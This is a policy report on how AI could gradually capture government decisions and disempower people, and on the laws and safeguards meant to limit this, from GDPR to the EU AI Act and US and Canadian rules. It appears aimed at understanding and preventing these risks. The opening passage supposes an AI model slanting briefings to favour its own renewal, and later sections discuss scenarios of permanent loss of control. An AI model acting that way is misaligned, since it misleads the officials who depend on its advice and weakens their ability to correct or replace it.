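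An intrusion leaves technical traces and has a victim who may complain, whereas a model that slightly favoured its own renewal would produce a series of reasonable-looking briefings, each of which might be accurate. Officials could check for this by comparing the model's advice about itself with its advice about similar products. A consistent preference would not prove that the model had goals, because it could also come from the supplier's training choices or from training data in which the product happened to get good reviews.

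## Could the loss of control become catastrophic or permanent?

The loss of control could in principle become catastrophic or permanent, but the case for this rests on arguments and simple models, and nobody has measured such a process. The best-known argument is that governments will have less reason to serve people once AI does the work they now need people to do. This could happen gradually, without a plot or an AI system with its own goals.

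A catastrophe and a permanent loss of control can occur separately. A government could make one disastrous decision on an AI system's advice and then regain full control, or it could lose control permanently while its people stayed well off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits, MiDAS and Horizon scandals did not meet the second condition, because outsiders eventually forced a reversal.

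### Why governments have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments serve their people partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, work in the economy and the administration, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without force. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. They draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that these needs helped to make states more responsive. A country that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

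AI could reduce a government's need for its citizens' taxes and cooperation. If AI systems earn most of the income, the government can fund itself by taxing their owners. If they do much of the work of the police and army, fewer people can refuse an order, and the government can more easily predict and stop protests. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, people may need AI even to understand their rights.

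Competition rewards governments that delegate decisions to AI. A state that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and ministries can save money by replacing staff with software. Leaders may also prefer software they control to officials, who can take bribes or build a rival power base. The argument from competition is most plausible for armed forces, since a country doesn't risk losing territory by processing disability claims more slowly than its neighbour.

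Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may fail to keep one another in check, because the connections between them can also spread a loss of human control. For example, a company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying for more of it. Attempts to fix the problem can also backfire. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports people with payments, the government gains leverage over people who used to be able to pressure it.

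Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that when the rich captured political institutions in the past, popular movements or the threat of unrest could restore some balance. They argue that AI could weaken people's economic, ideological, military and political power at the same time, leaving them without enough of any one kind to recover the others.

By the end of this process, strikes and protests have lost their force, and officials need AI to understand what their AI systems are doing. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to keep basic freedoms or meet basic needs. They think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction.

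There is much better evidence that states have depended on people than that this dependence will end. People's leverage depends less on how much of the work they do than on whether anything essential stops without them. If AI did 95% of a country's work but only people could repair the power lines, the repair crews could still bring the country to a halt. But everyone else would have lost that power, and the government could buy the crews' loyalty. Automation might therefore concentrate leverage in a few occupations before eliminating it entirely.

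### How far does the comparison with oil states go?

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that depends on AI income to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Such a government has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, researchers consistently find weaker democratic accountability in states that depend mainly on natural resources.

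The fall in taxes on work is the easiest part to put into numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on AI use, give a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. American workers have long received about 60% of national income. If ε is 1 (an invented value), the maximum is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5% of GDP. If the workers' share fell to 20%, the maximum would be 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. A government that spent more than that would have to get the rest from other sources.

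The formula does not show that the government would become less accountable, and the evidence from oil states is mixed. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to pay for public services and jobs. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live well but have little say in who governs.

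Norway was a democracy long before it found North Sea oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that income from outside the tax system may do more to keep autocrats in power than to destroy established democracies. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory, because politicians court them for their votes even though many receive more from the state than they pay in. But pensioners now live among working voters who expect to need the same protection later, so it is less clear that politicians would still court them if nearly everyone depended on the state.

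Governments may also find AI income harder to collect than oil income. Oil lies under a country's territory, whereas *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes income moving from workers to owners of capital and intellectual property who may be abroad. A government that could not tax those owners would be short of money and still have to bargain with whoever could pay.

The comparison with oil states is too mild in one respect. Oil pays for soldiers and officials but does not replace them, so even the richest oil state has to keep them loyal. If AI could do their work, a ruler would need their loyalty less than any oil monarch does. No state yet lives on AI income, so whether such a government would neglect its citizens is untested.

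### What would turn captured decisions into a catastrophe?

Most captured decisions would do limited harm. An office that wrongly refuses 2% of benefit claims causes hardship but does not threaten a country. Many such decisions could add up to a catastrophe only if they affected something essential on a large scale and pushed it in the same direction.

Suppose 400 agencies use AI advice to decide how much to spend on inspecting their AI systems. If each agency's budget is off by about 5%, at random and independently of the others, the error in the average budget is typically

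5% / √400 = 0.25%

When some agencies spend too much and others too little, their errors partly offset each other. If one widely used model makes all of them spend 5% too little, the average is off by the full 5%. A 5% cut would be survivable, but it would become dangerous if it recurred every year and led the agencies to miss worse errors.

Whether a country could recover depends partly on how long it could manage without the system. A benefits office that had lost its caseworkers would have to keep running the faulty system while it trained new staff, or pay everyone a rough estimate in the meantime. That would be expensive, but a country might have neither option if the system balanced its electricity supply from second to second.

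Recovery also depends on courts, auditors, legislators and journalists being able to find the fault. In an invented example, each of these four has an independent 30% chance of exposing a serious error in any year. The chance that it stays hidden for five years is

0.7^(4 × 5) ≈ 0.0008

or less than 1 in 1,000. If all four rely on a model that cannot detect the error, it stays hidden. If only one of them works independently, the chance of five years of concealment is 0.7^5, or about 17%. One independent body is therefore worth a great deal, provided it can force a change as well as report the problem. Robodebt continued for years after its critics had explained what was wrong.

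### When one mistake could be enough

Military decisions are the clearest case where capturing only a few could lead to disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the system showed. He was willing to act on that expectation, which did not come from the system.

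As with Horizon's shortfalls, most alarms can be false even when the system rarely makes a mistake. If a system never missed an attack and gave one false alarm every ten years, while the chance of a real attack was 1 in 1,000 each year, only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine. (These numbers are invented too.)

If a military commander has ten minutes to respond, an appeal or audit would come too late because it takes months, and nobody can undo a missile strike. An AI system could therefore determine the decision during those ten minutes, even if the armed forces could replace the system within a week. Keeping a person in charge only partly solves this problem, because that person may overrule a system that is right, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did.

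Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to create particularly strong pressure to adopt AI early, because being first can bring a large advantage. That is plausible, but they do not measure how much authority armed forces have already handed to AI, and the public inventories of government AI exclude defence.

Civil emergencies usually allow more time. A government can reopen a border it closed by mistake, although it cannot undo deaths or a financial panic. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the standard example of a self-fulfilling belief, in which customers think a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money and cause it to fail. An AI system's mistaken warning could start the same process if ministers visibly acted on it. Because the bank would then fail as predicted, anyone who checked afterwards could think the warning had been correct.

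### Does short-sightedness drive delegation?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to explain why governments would let their own abilities decline. Sahoo blames a tendency to prioritize visible crises over slow, hidden dangers. The paper considers a future in which governments allocate resources using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

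In Sahoo's account, these systems prioritise whatever attracts attention. Money and experts move from prevention to emergencies, and careful discussion starts to look like a harmful delay. As officials delegate more, they lose the ability to judge the results, which forces them to delegate even more. The systems keep applying the values their developers gave them, even after people's values have changed.

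Sahoo turns part of this into an equation. If C is an institution's capacity to challenge AI recommendations and D is the share of decisions it delegates, then

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α)

where δ is the yearly loss from delegation and α is the loss from disuse, which applies only when the capacity goes unused. (This α has nothing to do with the capital share above.) Sahoo assumes a threshold below which rebuilding is no longer feasible and calculates when capacity would reach it:

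| Scenario | δ | α | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| Middle | 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| Fast | 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

Sahoo's equation has no term for hiring, training or reform, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Any steady loss must eventually take it below any threshold. This explains why a threshold exists in all three scenarios, which Sahoo presents as a robust result. It also explains the finding that channels for challenging decisions, together with protected minimum budgets for high-impact problems, only delay the outcome.

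A small change to the equation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the institution also rebuilds a fraction r of its missing capacity each year. With full delegation and no use, the middle scenario loses 17% a year, and capacity settles at

r / (r + 0.17)

of its full level. If r is 5%, that is about 23%, and if r is 17%, it is half. The institution would still be much weaker, but whether it could recover would depend on where the threshold lies, and nobody has measured that.

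Sahoo takes the loss rates from research on outsourcing, privatisation and individual skills, which may not apply to ministries using AI. Sahoo also tests the theory against US federal budgets, reporting that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages cannot be right, because the government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is less than 6% of that. They would fit a total of about $175 billion, which may be the sum of the two categories Sahoo compares. Even correct figures would not show that delegation to AI caused the fall, since AGI was not allocating the money.

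Using a narrower model, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) proves that an AI adviser rewarded for approval can gain by making one person more reliant on it, if the relationship lasts long enough. Experiments have measured some steps in these arguments, such as how far a chatbot can shift an opinion. No study has measured the full loop in a government, where delegating decisions erodes the ability to make them and that loss leads to more delegation.

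### Slow adoption, elections and resistance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, offer the best-known alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between new AI capabilities, useful products built on them, and widespread use of those products. Widespread use takes longest because organisations have to change their rules, jobs and habits. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to reorganise production around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect much human work to shift towards specifying, monitoring and controlling AI systems, so more capable systems need not gain more power.

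Evidence from government is mixed. Large agencies gave chatbots to thousands of staff within a few years, but giving staff a drafting tool is very different from giving AI authority over decisions. Robodebt caused harm without any advanced AI, so slow adoption does not guarantee protection against careless delegation. The rules and contracts that delay a new system can also keep a bad one in place, as Michigan found when it wanted to replace MiDAS.

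Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond to a related objection, that societies will adapt without a plan, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They argue that institutions may have years instead of decades to adapt, and that concentrated wealth could weaken the groups that would press for change. The speed of AI progress supports their concern about time, but whether a government can adapt fast enough depends on how quickly it delegates decisions to AI, which it can partly choose.

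Elections and courts are another reason to expect correction. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, notes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting could continue but matter less if politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. One test is whether benefit awards rise after voters elect a government that promises easier access to benefits and it changes the rules. If awards stayed the same because the software kept applying the old standard and nobody could correct it, the election would have lost much of its effect in that area.

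Jedlička's main objection is that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe only the feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, people slide towards disaster without organising against it, although new technologies have often provoked conflict and reform. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. The Dutch benefits scandal gives this objection some support, since it brought down a government and may have made civil servants warier of algorithms.

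Jedlička somewhat overstates how passive people are in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues consider regulation, redistribution and other forms of resistance, and they think intervention is still possible. They doubt that such measures will last, because each one gives up some of AI's economic benefits and rival countries may not follow, but they give much less attention to resistance that succeeds. Including successful resistance makes a smooth, unstoppable decline less likely. It does not make the future safe, because Jedlička expects the conflict itself to be disruptive.

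### Could obedient AI make rulers stronger?

If AI does what leaders tell it, the leaders may gain the power that other people lose. Kulveit and colleagues list greater control as one reason governments will want AI. That shift in power would strengthen rulers and weaken courts, officials and citizens, or at the extreme lead to the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

This is a good objection to the idea that AI systems will necessarily end up in charge, but citizens would have lost their influence either way. The remedies differ, because making AI more obedient would help a ruler who was losing control of it but make things worse for citizens who were losing their influence over that ruler.

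A ruler's control might not last either. Someone who governs through thousands of AI systems cannot check most of what they do, and competition with other states could push the ruler to check even less. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The aristocrats lost to people with ambitions of their own, so the example supports a warning about rival companies better than one about obedient software.

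### Forecasts for 2030 to 2040

Kulveit and colleagues quote a dated forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 he put a 50% chance on people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to human extinction. He placed 80% of that probability between 2030 and 2040, which gives

0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

for that decade, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The multiplication only spreads his stated belief across dates. In the quoted passage, Critch explains how he expects it to happen, through the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people, but he does not derive the 50% or the dates. He is also predicting something far more extreme than the capture of government decisions, which could happen without extinction and well before it.

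Sahoo's model comes closest to deriving when the threshold would be reached, but its results range from 8 to 50 years. Counting from 2026, that would put the threshold between 2034 and 2076, but the model assumes that AGI is already allocating resources when the count begins.

One could also estimate the probability from the argument's premises. If the argument needs five things to be true, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 33% chance of being right. At 60% each, the chance is 8%. Reasonable people could defend either set of numbers, but neither can be used to estimate the date. A forecaster would need to know how fast governments are handing over decisions, and governments do not publish how often their decisions follow an AI system's output.

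## What does the law require when AI shapes an official decision?

Legal duties usually depend on how much a system influences a decision, and each jurisdiction tests this differently. European data protection law has rules for decisions that no person makes, and the EU's highest court has extended them to some scores that decision-makers almost always follow. Duties under the EU's AI Act depend mainly on what a system is for. US federal rules apply when an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision, while Canada's apply even when a system only assists with one. These rules rarely cover AI advice on policy.

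Suppose a benefits office uses software trained on past claims to score each new claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that it contains an error. When the score is above 70, an official looks at the claim and decides whether to stop the payments. The official stops them in 97 of every 100 such cases. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rule | Influence that triggers duties | Does the example qualify? |
|---|---|---|
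| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | The decision is solely automated, or a decision-maker draws strongly on a score | Probably |
| EU AI Act | The system has a listed use and can materially influence the outcome | Probably, but the duties start in December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | It should, but the agency makes that judgement |
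| Canada's directive | The system assists or replaces an official's judgement | Yes |
| UK data protection law | No person is meaningfully involved | It depends on what the official does |
| UK transparency standard | The tool significantly influences a decision | Yes |

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the right applies only if a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. Stopping someone's benefits clearly meets the last condition.

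The right has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to governments because a parliament could use it to let the benefits office stop payments automatically. Article 22 therefore restrains officials more than it restrains legislators.

In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an office avoid the rule by having someone sign each decision. Under the guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and routinely applying the computer's result without influencing it does not count as review. The guidelines are harder to apply to an official who opens every file and still agrees with the computer 97 times in 100.

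The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse someone a loan. The court had to decide whether calculating the score was itself a decision or only preparation for the bank's decision.

The court ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that the opposite ruling would let companies circumvent Article 22 and leave a gap in protection. The agency could then say it had decided nothing, while the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

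The example looks similar, particularly if a contractor or central government unit calculates the score and a local office stops the payments. But the judgment concerns scores used to make or end contracts, and a benefit is not a contract. The court also took the claim about "almost all cases" from the German court and did not set a percentage.

Austria's highest administrative court applied the ruling to a public body two weeks later. The country's employment service had planned to score jobseekers' chances of finding work, with counsellors deciding what help each person received. The court sent the case back to a lower court to examine how far the counsellors' decisions would depend on the score. The reasoning in SCHUFA can therefore apply to public bodies, at least in Austria.

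### Following a score and depending on it

"Draws strongly" is close to the idea of dependence, but the evidence in SCHUFA measured something slightly different. It showed how often refusal followed a low score, not what the bank would have done without one. Compare two invented offices:

| | Payments stopped when officials see a high score | Payments stopped in the same cases when the score is hidden | Difference |
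|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 97% | 90% | 7 points |
| Office B | 65% | 25% | 40 points |

Office A resembles the bank in SCHUFA, although its officials would have stopped most of the payments without the score. Office B's officials reject about a third of the high scores, so a court might conclude that they exercise real judgement. Yet the score changes nearly six times as many outcomes in Office B as in Office A.

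A court could deal with this by asking for a test in which officials decide without seeing the scores, but claimants can't run one and few offices will have done so. How often officials follow a score is much easier to prove, which may be reason enough to use that measure. Article 22 could then fail to cover an office where software strongly influences decisions but does not determine nearly all of them.

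### What must the explanation contain?

If Article 22 applies, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that SCHUFA left the scope of this right open. The CJEU addressed the question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

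The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's summary of the ruling, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, says the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims that some of the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court can examine that information privately and decide what to release.

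A mathematical formula would not be enough, because few people could use it. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. In the benefits example, the office might tell a claimant that the score was 74 because two employers had reported different dates, and that matching dates would have produced a score of 58. The claimant could then ask one employer to correct the record.

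That explanation works for a score with a few known inputs. A refusal drafted by a language model is harder to test in this way, so an office may not be able to give claimants the explanation the ruling entitles them to.

### Has the EU changed Article 22?

The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules, but the article has not changed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the new wording the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

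Member states resisted the change, and according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a first compromise draft dropped it. An April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a new version that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that, under the exception for contracts, a company could automate a decision even if a person was able to make it. A May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) kept a line from the Commission's proposal that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

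This would matter to banks and insurers but make little difference to a benefits office, whose decisions seldom involve a contract with the claimant. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which it still lacked on 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

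### The AI Act goes by what the system is for

The EU AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses, which largely avoids the need to measure how much a system influences a decision. The list includes judging whether people qualify for public benefits and many uses in policing, migration and the courts. A system with one of these purposes can be high-risk even if officials often reject its output.

A system's influence on the decision still matters because there is an exception for systems that don't materially affect the outcome, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a person's assessment. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate something about them, as the benefits score does. A supplier would have a weak argument if it claimed that the score selects claims for review and doesn't judge eligibility,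 since 97% of the selected claimants lose their payments.

A tool that summarises claimants' files is a harder case, because its supplier could describe it as preparation for the official's own assessment, even though what the summary leaves out can decide the claim. The rules are less likely to cover a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer did not intend it for benefit claims. But if an office starts using one to assess eligibility, it can take on a provider's legal duties, which are heavier than a user's. Many officials who paste a file into a chatbot probably don't know this.

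The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the act names explicitly, though whether this awareness changes what they do has to be tested.

Public bodies that use these systems must also assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, tell the people affected that the system is in use, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must register their use in an EU database, but the part covering policing, migration and border control is closed to the public.

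People affected by a high-risk system will also have a right to an explanation of its role in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when an official makes a real decision based on the output. The claimant in the example would not have to prove that the official almost always followed the score.

The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from August 2026, but they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay comes from the AI part of the omnibus, which EU institutions provisionally agreed on 7 May (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026) and adopted on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The original act also gave public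 authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use. A benefits office could therefore use its existing score for years before these safeguards apply.

### "A principal basis" in the United States

The main US federal rules come from a White House memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It covers how agencies use AI, while the president's order on neutral models applies to what they buy. The memorandum classes a use as high-impact if the AI output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services.

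According to the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so the official's signature in the example doesn't determine whether the use qualifies. Because the test refers to "a" principal basis, a decision can have more than one, and the score could qualify even if the official's reading of the file was equally important. Agencies that exclude a tool because it isn't the sole basis for a decision are applying a narrower test than the memorandum's.

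The Federation of American Scientists points out that the Biden administration's definition of rights-impacting AI also used the phrase "a principal basis". The list of uses that agencies must presume are covered did narrow, since significant influence used to be enough. OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without meeting the definition of high-impact AI.

This gives agencies room to exclude tools that matter in combination. Imagine that one tool selects a claim for review, another summarises the file and a third scores it. In a borderline case, each has an independent 30% chance of changing the outcome. The chance that at least one does so is

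1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%

although the agency could argue that none of the three is a principal basis for the decision.

For high-impact uses, the memorandum requires seven minimum practices. Agencies must test a system before using it. If the supplier won't share the model or its data, they can give the system test cases and examine its answers. They must write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. They must also monitor the system for problems, including changes after deployment, and train the staff who use it. The other three practices concern human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public.

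Several of these requirements address the correction part of the test for capture. For example, monitoring could reveal that a supplier's new version had raised the refusal rate. The independent reviewer is a weaker protection because they work for the same agency. The departments' own lawyers had identified the problem with Robodebt, but the scheme still went ahead.

Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risk or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An office that has lost its caseworkers could make a strong case for such a waiver, because it could not process claims while it fixed its software. The exception is sensible in an emergency, but the offices that depend most on their software can justify it most easily. The memorandum limits this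 problem by requiring a yearly review of each waiver and a public summary of the reasons.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact systems, and must safely stop using any system that does not comply. The published inventory does not report many of the required safeguards, and OMB does not appear to have publicly ordered an agency to switch off a system for missing the deadline. Enforcement is mostly up to the agencies and the White House. A claimant could challenge a decision under other laws, but the memorandum itself provides no obvious way to sue.

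In December 2024, New York's governor signed a stricter law for state agencies, which would have allowed automated systems in public benefits only with continuing, meaningful human review. Amendments in early 2025 removed most of this, leaving mainly disclosure duties, including the state inventory of AI systems, and protections for public employees. The amended law might require the office in the example to list its score, but it would not determine how closely the official had to examine each claim.

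### When must a person decide?

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, has the lowest threshold of these rules for decisions about individuals. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including systems that follow fixed rules. It therefore covers the benefits score regardless of how often the official agrees with it.

The duties then depend on the likely harm. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels:

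| Level | Likely effects | Who may decide? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Small, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, continuing and difficult to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

Departments must publish the assessment. At the higher levels they must also explain refusals without being asked and get outside experts to review the system.

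A wrongly stopped benefit could be Level II if the office usually restores payments within days, or Level III if claimants lose their homes while they wait. The department answers the questionnaire itself, so it has some influence over the result. But the office in the example would already satisfy the Level III rule, because an official makes every final decision. The directive can therefore require a person to make the formal decision without ensuring that the person has effective control.

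The same difficulty arose in a 2023 Canadian case, Haghshenas v Canada. An applicant for a work permit complained that the refusal had come from Chinook, software that helps immigration officers process applications. The Federal Court found that, on the evidence, a visa officer had made the decision, not the software. That may well have been true, since Chinook mainly displays applicants' information and helps officers write notes. But a court that considers only who made a decision, and not what determined it, could miss capture entirely.

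Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses the second question more directly. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The official's 97% agreement rate would be relevant evidence, though a court would also want to know how long the official spent on each file and what information it contained.

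The same act made it easier to automate decisions. The old British rule, like Article 22, prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. Since February 2026, organisations can generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so an office that used medical files to stop disability payments could not rely on the general permission.

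Britain's transparency standard is broader and covers tools that significantly influence a decision affecting the public. The benefits score would need a public record even if the official's involvement was meaningful. But the standard is central government policy, not statute, and if the department fails to publish the record, the claimant gains no right to have a decision overturned. The US inventory has a firmer basis because Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

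### Fixed rules, policy advice and national security

Some of the rules apply only to AI and would not cover other automated systems like those that caused past scandals. M-25-21 excludes software that follows only rules written by people, and the AI Act does much the same. A new Robodebt that averaged income with a fixed formula would probably fall outside both. Canada's directive would cover it, and so would Article 22 in a European country if no official meaningfully reviewed the debts.

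Most of these laws are also written for decisions about a particular person. When a minister asks a chatbot why small firms are slow to adopt AI, there is no applicant to notify or refusal to appeal. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not systems that advise elected politicians. Canada's directive covers administrative decisions, which leaves out most policymaking.

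The law is less clear when AI drafts a regulation. If an American agency adopted an AI draft almost unchanged, the output could arguably be a principal basis for an action with legal effects. The agency would more likely describe the tool as a writing aid, since officials had approved the text. Under ordinary administrative law, the agency would still usually have to publish the proposed regulation and respond to comments. This gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes, which they don't get when AI shapes private advice to a minister.

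These rules also require systems to be assessed one at a time. Ten offices could each complete an honest impact assessment of the same model without anyone considering the errors they would share. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks across society, but those assessments concern the model, and the developer may not know how many agencies use it for similar decisions. The US memorandum creates a council of agencies' AI officers, which could compare such information, but its listed tasks do not include looking for shared errors.

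The 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, comes closest to addressing the whole institution. It requires states to take steps to keep AI from undermining the independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions, including the courts and the separation of powers. For individual cases, it requires that people get enough information to contest decisions that AI made or "substantially informed", which would include those informed by the benefits score.

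The convention is broad but lets states choose most of the measures, and no international court enforces it directly. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that have ratified it. States can exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defence.

Other rules have similar exemptions. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. M-25-21 excludes AI in national security systems, and its minimum practices do not bind the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department is exempt from the public inventory, but its ordinary office systems can still be subject to the minimum practices.

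Publishing how a system detects missiles could help an enemy evade it, but secret systems can still be subject to legal duties. A government could keep an impact assessment classified and still let a cleared judge or legislative committee examine it. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive on weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but let the department decide how much was appropriate.

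### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so no one has yet enforced them against a government. National governments will decide whether public authorities can be fined under the act. Until the duties apply, older laws are more useful, and they have stopped or changed several systems in which officials formally remained involved.

In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several agencies to flag people for possible welfare fraud. The flags led to investigations, not automatic refusals. The court relied on the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and found the system too opaque for anyone to check adequately. It therefore did not need to establish that officials almost always followed the flags.

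In Britain, campaigners brought a legal challenge to a Home Office tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Officials still decided every application, but the campaigners argued that the tool discriminated, which would have been unlawful however much or little it influenced each decision. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled.

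In some countries, regulators can also fine public bodies under data protection law, though the amounts may do little to change those bodies' incentives. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality in childcare benefit cases in unlawful and discriminatory ways. The fine was less than 0.2% of what the Dutch state has since paid the victims, and it was paid by one public body to another.

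## Which safeguards would detect or prevent capture?

No known safeguard reliably prevents capture, but an office can measure how much its officials defer to a system and keep the ability to correct it. Human review is the most common safeguard, but it is often weak. Offices could test it by giving officials some deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many they accept. Most other proposals are plausible but have had little testing in government.

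### The case against relying on human review

Governments often respond to concerns about an algorithm by requiring an official to oversee each decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that take this approach. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may override the software, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems.

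Part of the problem is that an agency may adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and then the judge's discretion doesn't settle the doubts about its accuracy.

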